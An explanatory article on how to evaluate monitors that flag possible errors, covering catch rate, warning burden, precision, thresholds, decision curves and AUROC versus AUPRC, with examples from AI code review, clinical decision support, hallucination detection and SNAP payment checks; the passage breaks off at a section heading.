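# Catch Rate and Warning Burden: How to Evaluate a Monitor That Flags Possible Errors

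## What an error-flagging monitor does and the numbers that describe it

An error-flagging monitor checks outputs and flags possible errors. The outputs may come from a machine, such as a chatbot's answers, or a person, such as a programmer's code or a doctor's prescriptions. Each flag is a warning about one output, sent to a recipient, the person or model that decides what to do about it. A monitor can nearly always catch more real errors by flagging more readily, but it then also flags more outputs that were fine, and the recipient has to look at each of those. So any claim about how good a monitor is needs at least two numbers, one for the errors it catches and one for its false flags.

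One such monitor is a language model that reviews code at OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it reads a proposed change to a program, searches the rest of the code, runs parts of it, and leaves a comment for whoever proposed the change when it finds a likely bug. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

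AI Consult does a similar job for clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a language model checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a red flag helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

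A monitor can also be built into the system it checks. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) attached a small classifier to a language model. The classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. It does this while the model is still writing, so the model can decline to answer when the risk looks high.

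### The two-by-two table

Each output is either wrong or correct, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of numbers in this table. Different fields have different names for them.

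| Measure | How to work it out | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | wrong outputs ÷ all outputs | 100/1,000 = 10% | base rate, prevalence |
| Catch rate | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 80/100 = 80% | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate |
| Warning burden | flagged correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs | 45/900 = 5% | false positive rate, 1 − specificity |
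| Precision | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all flags | 80/125 = 64% | positive predictive value |
| Flag volume | all flags, per 100 outputs or per day | 12.5 per 100 | alert rate |
| Flags per caught error | all flags ÷ flagged wrong outputs | 125/80 ≈ 1.6 | number needed to evaluate |

The 45 false flags are 5% of the correct outputs and 36% of all flags. Both figures are right, so a vendor who prefers the first and a recipient who prefers the second don't disagree about the facts. Weather forecasters call the first the false alarm rate and the second the false alarm ratio, and the names are easy to confuse. Even specialists make mistakes with this table. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a correction in the journal *Weather and Forecasting* subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", explains that its authors had earlier laid the table out in reverse of standard practice.

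A catch rate on its own says very little, because a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%. A less silly case comes from Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, who tested detectors of false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from a machine-learning conference against the papers under review, and found 20 reviews with a false claim. The language model GPT-OSS-120B flagged all 20. So did a version of another model, Qwen3-32B, that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job. But the first also flagged 376 of the 1,141 sound reviews and the second 252, which makes the burdens 33% and 22%. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three of the 20 and wrongly flagged only three reviews in all. (With 20 errors to find, three misses are a thin basis for ranking anything.)

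Low burden on its own is no better, since a monitor that never flags has a burden of zero.

Filling in the bottom row requires checking items the monitor didn't flag. Lin and colleagues could compute catch rates because their experts read every review without looking at any detector's flags. In a separate exercise, they ran their detector on 13,803 reviews, inspected 200 of the ones it flagged, and confirmed 11 as real errors. That gives a precision of 5.5% but no catch rate, because nobody read the unflagged reviews. OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure is a rough stand-in for precision, but it likewise doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

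### How the error rate sets precision

If the monitored system improves until only 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor doesn't change, it still catches 80% of the errors, now 8, and still flags 5% of the correct outputs, now about 50 of 990. Precision falls from 64% to 14%. The recipient has a little under half as many flags to read as before, but only a tenth as many of them are real errors.

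Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, which in the terms above is:

precision = (catch rate × error rate) ÷ [catch rate × error rate + burden × (1 − error rate)]

A quicker way to do this calculation in one's head is to use odds. The monitor in the example is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a correct one, so multiplying the odds of an error before the flag by 16 gives the odds after it. With 100 wrong outputs and 900 correct ones, the odds go from 1:9 to 16:9, or a 64% chance of an error. With 10 wrong and 990 correct, they go from 1:99 to 16:99, or 14%. In the table below, the catch rate stays at 80% and the burden at 5%, and only the error rate changes.

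| Error rate | Real errors flagged, per 10,000 outputs | Correct outputs flagged, per 10,000 outputs | Precision | Flags per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 63 |

Catch rate and warning burden determine precision only when combined with the error rate. As errors become rare, the share of outputs flagged approaches the burden, so the monitor would still flag 5 of every 100 outputs from a system that made no errors.

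Even a very good test can have low precision when the event is rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV on a test with a catch rate near 100% and a burden of 0.5%. About 1 in 5,000 people like the donor had the virus at the time, so the chance that the donor had it was only around 4%. For the same reason, a small change in burden can have a large effect on precision. With a catch rate of 99% and an event rate of 2%, their estimate for deterioration among patients on an ordinary hospital ward, raising the burden from 1% to 4% cuts precision from about 66% to 33%. They recommend that anyone evaluating a hospital warning score report the catch rate with at least one of precision, flags per caught case or the rate of alerts.

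The peer-review results show how much a benchmark can overstate precision. Lin and colleagues planted false claims in about half of their benchmark's reviews, and 87% of the fine-tuned detector's flags there were right. On the real reviews, 1.7% of which were wrong, only 7% of its flags (20 of 272) were right. Part of the drop came from a higher burden, which was 22% on the real reviews, compared with about 13% implied by the benchmark results. But most of it came from the lower error rate, since precision would still have fallen to roughly 10% if the detector had kept its benchmark rates. Precision can still be high when errors are rare, as it was for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a precision of 85% on the same real reviews because its burden was only 0.3%.

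### What counts as one output, and as an error

Both rates depend on what the evaluator counts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers a detector that scores every token. A typical answer in that study has about 120 tokens, so the detector has about 120 chances to raise a false flag on an error-free answer. To limit false flags to 1% of error-free answers, the false-flag rate per token has to be near 0.01%. At a rate of 1% per token, about 70% of error-free answers would get at least one false flag, if false flags were independent.

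Hospital data show the same thing without the independence assumption. NEWS2 is a score that English hospitals compute from six measurements of a patient's condition, and a score of 5 or above calls for an urgent review. It predicts deterioration rather than flagging errors, but the arithmetic is the same. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) covers about 100,000 admissions to a hospital in Birmingham. If only the first score of each patient's day counts, 5.3 scores per 100 patients per day reach the threshold. If every score counts, 37.6 do, because staff scored each patient 4.5 times a day on average and a sick patient can reach the threshold repeatedly. The larger figure is closer to the workload of the nurse or doctor who must respond.

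Correct outputs sometimes have no sensible unit to count. In a proposed change to a program, for example, there is no obvious number of sound things that a reviewer could have flagged but didn't. This may be why Trębacz and colleagues plot catch rate against precision and leave out burden.

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, depends on how people judge and count the flags. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes an audit of 606 flags that an automatic checker raised on answers about heart disease. The audit classed 284 as real errors, 235 as mistakes by the checker, and 87 as in between, either deviations across sources or mismatches between versions. Precision is 47% if those 87 count as false flags and 61% if they count as errors. The flags came from four variants of the answering system and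 repeated many of the same items. Counting each item once leaves 160 items, of which 59 are real errors, for a precision of 37%.

Another model often supplies the labels. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, mark which names and dates in an answer were false, then trained and scored their detector against those labels. To test the labeller, they planted 904 errors. It caught 729, a catch rate of 81%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. A human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. Because a detector is scored against these labels, mistakes in them distort its measured rates.

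### Why accuracy misleads: Finley's tornadoes

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the monitor classifies correctly. The case against relying on it alone dates back to tornado forecasts made in 1884. That spring, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He reported monthly success rates of about 95% or higher. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same counts.

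| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%, but 2,680 of those were correct forecasts of no tornado. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

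The other measures are much more informative. Finley's catch rate was 55% (28 of 51), the burden was 2.6% (72 of 2,752) and precision was 28%. His warnings were useful, since a tornado followed 28% of them but occurred in only 1.8% of all periods. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct warnings, since the reports from more than 800 stations were, as Finley noted, too sparse to cover the districts.

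Gilbert proposed dividing the 28 successes by the 123 periods with either a forecast or a tornado, leaving out the quiet periods. This gives 0.228, or 0.216 after a correction for lucky guesses. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed what amounts to catch rate minus burden, which for Finley is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. A forecaster who always warns or never warns scores zero on this measure, as it should be. But the measure weights a point of burden the same as a point of catch rate, and when errors are rare, a point of burden adds many more flags than a point of catch rate does.

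The worked example behaves as Finley's forecasts do. With 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, the monitor's accuracy is 93.5%, compared with 90% for a monitor that never flags. With 10 errors, its accuracy is about 95%, compared with 99% for one that never flags. Judged by accuracy alone, the hospital, the clinic or the software company should switch the monitor off in the second case, even though all 10 errors would then go through.

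### The threshold, and what can learn

Most monitors compute a score for each output and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds both correct and incorrect flags, so catch rate and burden usually rise together, though one may stay the same. The catch rate and burden at a given threshold are together called an operating point. NEWS2 is a convenient example because its scores are whole numbers and Pankhurst and colleagues report results at every threshold. In the figures used here, which include only each patient's first score of the day, 0.22% of scores were followed by death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours.

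| Flag at a score of | Catch rate | Burden | Precision | Flags per caught event (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 66% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 141 |
| 5 or more | 46% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 52 |
| 7 or more | 26% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 25 |

All three rows describe the same monitor with the same scoring method. Each row is one point on the monitor's trade-off curve, and the best point depends on how much harm misses and false flags cause.

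In monitors built on language models, the wording of the prompt often sets the threshold. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, called the number of issues to report "the most basic knob". A model told to list every possible issue catches more bugs, but with lower precision, than one told to report only serious bugs that the developer would surely fix. Penda set the thresholds of AI Consult through the examples in its prompt. Missing vital signs had to trigger a red flag. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red flags in early tests, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. A monitor with yellow and red flags has two thresholds and therefore two operating points.

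All of these numbers can change over time, because the monitor, the system it watches and the recipient of its flags can each learn. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B raised its catches on the real peer reviews from 19 to 20 and cut its false flags from 337 to 252. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid red flags before receiving them. If such learning makes errors rarer, precision drops even though the monitor hasn't changed. Clinicians who see too many flags may start to ignore them, but Penda's coaching got clinicians to leave fewer red flags unresolved. Trębacz and colleagues worry that programmers may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. These roles can also overlap. The clinician at Penda is both the system under watch and the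 recipient, and OpenAI's code reviewer shares an underlying model with the code generator whose work it checks, so the company expects the two to improve together.

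## Theory: how costs and error rates decide the best threshold

The best threshold for a monitor depends on how well its scores separate wrong outputs from correct ones, how common errors are, and how bad a missed error is compared with a false flag. Most of the theory comes from psychologists studying perception and from doctors deciding whom to test or treat. It applies to error monitors with little change.

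### From two sets of scores to a trade-off curve

A monitor gives wrong outputs higher scores on average than correct ones, but the two distributions overlap because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that score above the threshold, and the burden is the share of correct outputs that do. Moving the threshold across the range of scores traces out the trade-off curve between them.

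*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with two normal (bell-shaped) distributions that have means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives a catch rate of 93% and a burden of 31%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts the burden to 7% but also lowers the catch rate to 69%. Improving both at once requires a monitor whose distributions overlap less.

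Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their threshold becomes stricter, not because they get worse at telling good items from bad. The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies.

If both distributions are normal and equally spread out, one number describes the separation. It is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

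d′ = z(catch rate) − z(burden)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The monitor from the earlier example has a catch rate of 80% and a burden of 5% (operating point A). The 5% burden puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the correct outputs' mean, and the 80% catch rate puts it 0.84 below the wrong outputs' mean, so the means are 2.49 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold to 0.84 above the correct outputs' mean raises the burden to 20% and the catch rate to 95% (operating point B). A and B have the same d′ and could belong to the same monitor.

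The formula fails when the spreads differ, and they often do. One can check this by calculating d′ at several thresholds to see whether it stays the same, as *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* does for individual listeners. It changes for NEWS2, the hospital score, whose d′ in the Birmingham figures is about 1.55 at a threshold of 7 and 1.23 at a threshold of 3. Anyone who used d′ to compare a ward that responds at 7 with one that responds at 3 would conclude that the first had a better score, even though both use NEWS2.

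Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, measured how often this mistake happens. They simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had equal separation but different thresholds. A sound measure should show a significant difference in about 5% of such experiments. The standard measures, including d′ and catch rate minus burden (Peirce's measure for Finley's tornadoes), showed one too often. The measure they recommend, d_a, stayed near 5% in almost all the settings they simulated. It divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads, so estimating it requires more than one operating point. Errors in d′ can be large. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes an observer with some real ability (a d_a of 0.39) whose d′ would be zero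 at a lenient enough threshold.

### The best catch rate for a fixed burden

If the burden must not exceed 5%, the monitor should rank outputs by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence about an output occurs with wrong outputs as with correct ones. It should flag the outputs with the highest ratios first and stop when the burden reaches the limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, for statistical tests in general, that no other rule that uses the same evidence and stays within the limit catches more errors.

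The proof compares kinds of output by their likelihood ratio, which is the catch rate gained per unit of burden added by flagging them. If a rule flagged a low-ratio output but not a high-ratio one, swapping them would catch more errors for the same burden.

The slope of the best possible trade-off curve at any point therefore equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the curve gets flatter as the monitor flags more. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the ratio at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.37, so the last outputs flagged there add 0.37 points of catch rate for each point of burden.

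Ranking outputs by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that they are wrong, so a monitor whose scores are accurate probabilities already follows the best rule. A simple threshold can do worse than this rule when the scores of wrong and correct outputs have unequal spreads. If the scores of wrong outputs vary more than those of correct ones, a very low score may also be more typical of a wrong output, and a monitor that flags only high scores will miss these low-scoring errors. The theorem does not determine how much burden to allow, because that depends on costs.

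### What one more catch costs

Moving from A to B raises both the catch rate and the burden by 15 points. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the error rate.

| Error rate | Extra errors caught, per 10,000 outputs | Extra false flags, per 10,000 outputs | False flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 750 | 1 |
| 10% | 150 | 1,350 | 9 |
| 1% | 15 | 1,485 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | about 1,500 | 999 |

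At a 10% error rate, B is the better choice if catching an error is worth more than 9 false flags. At 1%, it has to be worth more than 99. In general:

false flags per extra catch = (rise in burden ÷ rise in catch rate) × (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate

Applying this to ever smaller steps shows that the best threshold is the point where lowering it further would add more cost from false flags than gain from catches. At that point, the slope of the trade-off curve equals (cost of a false flag ÷ gain from a catch) × (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate.

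The same rule is simpler in terms of probabilities. The monitor should flag an output when the chance that the output is wrong exceeds cost ÷ (cost + gain). If a catch is worth 9 false flags, the cut-off is 10%. This version has no separate term for the error rate because the probability already accounts for it.

This works only with calibrated scores, meaning that about 10% of the outputs scored at 10% are wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The 894 women in the test had 23% more cancers than the model predicted. If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for calibrated scores is 10%, but for this model a cut-off of 6% minimised the total harm.

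The next table shows the best threshold for the monitor that can reach A and B, assuming that a catch is worth 20 false flags and that the distributions are normal with equal spread.

| Error rate | Best catch rate | Best burden | Precision | Flags per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 17.8% | 37% | about 2,550 |
| 1% | 73% | 3.0% | 20% | about 370 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.2% | 13% | about 28 |

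The monitor and the costs are the same in all of these rows. If the monitored system's errors become rarer, the operator should raise the threshold and accept a lower catch rate. In the last row, the best catch rate is only 37%, because catching more errors would add more costs than it would save.

### Break-even precision

The cost rule also gives the lowest precision at which a flag is worth raising. In their post on code review, Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of one finding as follows, where P is the probability that the finding is correct:

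P × saving − verification cost − (1 − P) × false-flag cost

The recipient pays the verification cost either way, and the false-flag cost is any further damage, such as an unnecessary change to working code. Setting the expression to zero and solving for P gives:

break-even precision = (verification cost + false-flag cost) ÷ (saving + false-flag cost)

If checking a flag takes 5 minutes, a false flag wastes another 5, and catching a real bug saves 95, the break-even precision is (5 + 5) ÷ (95 + 5), or 10%. The saving should count only bugs that the programmer fixes and that nobody would otherwise have caught in time. If the saving is smaller than the time spent checking, break-even precision is above 100%, so the flag isn't worth raising even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

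The break-even figure applies to each flag, so a monitor's average precision can be above it even when some flags fall below it. At a 10% error rate, 35% of the flags at point B are right, but only 10% of the flags that B adds to A are right. With the times above, those extra flags take as much time as they save, so both points save 6,750 minutes per 1,000 outputs. A threshold between the two, with a catch rate of 89% and a burden of 11%, would save about 7,080 minutes. If break-even precision were 20%, B's average would still be above it, yet moving from A to B would lose time.

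Trębacz and colleagues argue that precision matters more than catch rate for a tool that people use, because people bypass a noisy one. In the formula, the cost of a false flag rises with the number of false flags, because a programmer who stops reading the flags also misses later correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues put catch rate first for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training. No programmer has to read those flags, so the company tolerates more false ones to catch more mistakes. When a model receives the flags, researchers can estimate break-even precision by varying the share of false flags and measuring whether the model's work improves.

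### Three ways to report the trade-off

An evaluator can fix the burden and report the catch rate. This suits a recipient with limited time, such as one who can check 20 flags a day, for whom 20 is the natural limit. It also makes two monitors easy to compare, and the Neyman-Pearson result is about this comparison. But a limit on burden doesn't limit the number or the share of false flags. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead uses a measure that limits the share of flags that are false and looks for the highest catch rate within that limit.

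Fixing the catch rate and reporting the burden is attractive when a miss could be disastrous, or when a regulator requires a minimum. Van Calster and colleagues object that a requirement to find at least 90% of cancers has no basis in decision theory, however reasonable it sounds, because it can imply very different thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity. For the monitor above, holding the catch rate at 95% means accepting about 24 false flags for the last error caught when the error rate is 10%, and about 270 when it is 1%. Few people would value catching an error that much more just because errors had become rarer. Fixing the burden has the same flaw. At a burden of 5%, the last error caught comes with about 3 false flags when the error rate is 10%, and about 36 when it is 1%.

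Weighting missed errors and false flags by how much harm each does avoids this problem, because the threshold then changes with the error rate. It is the only one of these methods that can show whether using the monitor is better than not using it. But people disagree about the weights, and a vendor can choose ones that make its product look good. A single total also doesn't show whether a monitor did well by catching many errors or by raising few false flags.

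To compare monitors, it is usually enough to fix the burden or the number of flags, but deciding whether to adopt one requires estimates of what missed errors and warnings cost. Publishing the catch rate, burden and error rate at several thresholds lets readers make these calculations themselves.

### Net benefit when the costs are uncertain

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way around the disagreement about prices in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They calculate the value of a test at every plausible price and plot the results. The value, called net benefit, is the number of real cases found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm counted as a fraction of a case. For a monitor:

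net benefit = catch rate × error rate − burden × (1 − error rate) × w

The weight w of a false flag is p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the break-even precision. If p is 10%, each false flag offsets one ninth of the benefit of a caught error. Only the ratio of a false flag's harm to a caught error's benefit matters, so neither needs a monetary value. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) trace the idea to Peirce in *Decision curve analysis revisited*.

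The table below gives the net benefit of A and B per 1,000 outputs at a 10% error rate. Flagging everything is the same as having the recipient check every output. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Break-even precision | False flags that one catch is worth | A | B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 79 | 91 | 82 |
| 5% | 19 | 78 | 86 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
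| 20% | 4 | 69 | 50 | −125 |

A score of 75 is as good as catching 75 errors with no false flags. Plotting each column against break-even precision gives a decision curve. Threshold B is better when break-even precision is below 10%, and A is better when it is above 10%, so people who disagree about the exact break-even precision can still agree on the threshold if their figures are on the same side of 10%. A monitor is better than flagging nothing only when its precision is above the break-even figure. At a 1% error rate and a break-even precision of 10%, A scores 2.5 and B scores −12.5, so B is worse than having no monitor.

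Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest finding the plausible range of thresholds by asking how many biopsies a doctor would perform to find one aggressive prostate cancer. In their example, a urologist would do no more than 10, which gives a threshold of 10%. The urologist can imagine colleagues going as low as 6% or 7%, but rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Few patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%, so the range is 5% to 20%. For a code reviewer, the question would be how many comments a programmer would check to find one real bug.

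In one worked example, 25 of 100 men with raised levels of a blood marker have aggressive cancer. A new test is positive for 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with aggressive cancer, so its catch rate is 88%. For a doctor willing to do 10 biopsies per cancer found, the test has a net benefit of 16.4 per 100 men, compared with 16.7 for doing a biopsy on everyone. The test is worth using only for doctors and patients who are keener than this doctor to avoid biopsies.

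*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) argues that if nobody can give even a rough range of reasonable thresholds, a prediction is no use for making decisions, because nobody can tell whether a risk of 40% is high or low. That seems right for a doctor deciding whether to operate. It is less convincing for a company that sells one monitor to thousands of teams, though the company can still publish its decision curve.

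A more serious weakness is that net benefit gives every false flag the same weight and assumes that people act on the flags as planned, which hospital staff may not do. In the experience of Romero-Brufau and colleagues, the number of alerts per day has a "sweet spot". Too many alerts wear staff out, and with too few, staff forget how to respond. A decision curve includes neither effect, so the best point on it is a starting estimate that a trial may overturn.

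### What the area under the curve measures

Many evaluations reduce the trade-off curve to the area beneath it, known as AUROC, AUC or the C-statistic. This area equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In the normal model with equal spreads, the area depends only on d′, and for the monitor with points A and B it is 0.96. Even with an area this high, only 14% of the flags at point A are right when the error rate is 1%.

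Romero-Brufau and colleagues call the area under the ROC curve uninformative for hospital warning scores because it doesn't account for how rare deterioration is and includes thresholds that no hospital would use. They illustrate this with two invented scores, Red with an area of 0.93 and Blue with 0.88. At the thresholds they compare, Red catches 85% of deteriorations and generates 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which one in nine is correct. Blue catches 70% and generates 6 alerts, of which one in three is correct. Red can't match that precision at any threshold.

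The paper favours Blue, but under the cost rule the choice depends on how many extra alerts a ward would accept to catch one more deterioration, which the areas under the curves don't measure. In the paper's example, about two patients in 100 deteriorate each day, so Red catches 0.3 more per day than Blue for 10 more alerts, or one more for every 33 extra alerts. A ward that thought a caught deterioration was worth 40 checks should choose Red.

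Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because it measures separation and was never meant to include costs. But they also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. The two groups therefore agree that AUROC can't justify putting a monitor into use, which is the most important point here. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the scores for each outcome. The version published in a medical journal a year later, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same four recommendations.

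### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against catch rate. Many machine-learning researchers say the area under this curve (AUPRC) is a better measure than AUROC when errors are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

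AUROC and AUPRC both average the burden over the thresholds at which the monitor would just catch each wrong output. AUROC gives all these thresholds equal weight. AUPRC divides the burden at each threshold by the share of outputs flagged there, so false flags on the outputs the monitor scores highest count for more.

In a small example, a monitor ranks ten outputs from most to least suspicious, and the second and sixth are wrong. AUROC is 0.69, and AUPRC, calculated as the usual average precision, is 0.42. Moving the second output up to first raises AUROC to 0.75 and AUPRC to 0.67. Moving the sixth up to fifth instead also raises AUROC to 0.75, but raises AUPRC only to 0.45. So whether or not errors are rare, the better measure depends on which ranking mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are the main concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive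 laboratory tests, and AUROC when missed cases are the main concern, as in cancer screening.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which errors are common. In a simulation with error rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, choosing changes by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version made it worse within the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar rates, and closer to the prediction where the rates differed more. A company that used AUPRC to choose a code reviewer might therefore get one that had improved mainly on its most error-prone projects.

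Despite the criticism, *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting rare classes such as credit-card fraud, repeats the claim that AUPRC is more informative when classes are very unequal. It argues that AUROC may hardly change even when a method gets much better at finding rare cases. Van Calster and colleagues agree with McDermott and colleagues and add that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and changes with the error rate.

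McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't make AUPRC better than AUROC. But AUROC gives every threshold equal weight, so for a monitor that will only ever run at a burden of 1% or 2%, most of the area comes from thresholds its users would never choose. AUPRC emphasizes the top of the ranking, which is closer to what they need, but reporting precision and catch rate at the few thresholds they might use is better than either area.

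### What assumed rates can show: food-benefit payments

Sometimes a planner has to choose before anyone has measured a monitor's rates. SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, is an example. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of the benefits they issue must pay part of the benefit costs themselves. Some could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One remedy is for experienced staff to check cases before any money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses records of past payment errors to simulate two ways of directing those checks. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by risk. In the other, a language model reads the case files and flags specific discrepancies.

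Chohlas-Wood simulates hypothetical AI flags, assuming that the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave some trace in the file and that 80% of its flags are right. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Without a flag, checking one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, AI flags alone bring 19 below 6%, risk ranking alone brings 25, and the two combined bring 26. Where risk ranking alone and the combination both get below 6%, risk ranking alone typically costs about seven times as much.

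Chohlas-Wood then varies the assumed share of detectable errors that the AI flags. At 60%, the combination still brings 25 jurisdictions below 6%, and at 100% it brings all 27 below 6%. But precision stays at 80% throughout, so these tests compare different monitors rather than different thresholds on one monitor. A real monitor that caught more errors by lowering its threshold would normally lose precision.

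Fixing precision at 80% also assumes that the monitor is better where errors are rarer. With a catch rate of 80%, that precision requires a burden of about 2.2% if one item in ten is wrong, and about 0.2% if one in a hundred is. In the normal model, d′ would have to rise from 2.9 to 3.7 to reach the lower burden at the same catch rate. The simulation sets the number of false flags separately for each state and type of error, so it makes this assumption for every rare type.

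Halving precision to 40% would add as much checking work as doubling the time per flag to 10 minutes, which was one of the other tests. In that test, risk ranking alone still costs 4.2 times as much as the combination. The comparison is only approximate, because staff using the combined method don't search a flagged case any further, so extra false flags would also leave more errors unfound. Precision could also be far below 40%. The fine-tuned peer-review detector's precision is 7%, and at 5 minutes per flag, staff would spend about 71 minutes checking flags for each real error flagged, compared with about 6 minutes at 80%.

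The simulation gives good reason to think that flags with the assumed rates would be worth having, even if the real rates were moderately worse. It can't show that any AI system reaches those rates on SNAP files, which Chohlas-Wood calls an open question. The proposed next steps are to compare AI flags with independent human assessments of the same cases, then run pilots that measure how long staff take to resolve the flags. Those pilots should also measure the burden on applicants, since a false flag can delay a household's benefits or lead to requests for more documents, and the simulation's 5 minutes of staff time include neither.

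## Tests on labelled outputs: what benchmarks of error monitors measure

Chohlas-Wood's simulation required an assumption about how often a monitor would be right. Testers usually measure this by collecting outputs, getting people or models to label each one right or wrong, and comparing the labels with the monitor's flags. They choose a threshold on one part of the data, the validation set, and measure the catch rate and burden on another, the test set. Measuring them on the validation set would overstate the monitor's performance, because the testers picked the threshold that happened to work best there.

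Related outputs have to stay in the same part of the dataset. If a model answers one question ten times and each part gets some of the answers, a monitor can do well on the test just by recognising the question.

Even among tests that get all this right, the same monitor's catch rate can vary widely, depending on what the tester counts as a catch and which errors the test contains.

### Flags that come too late

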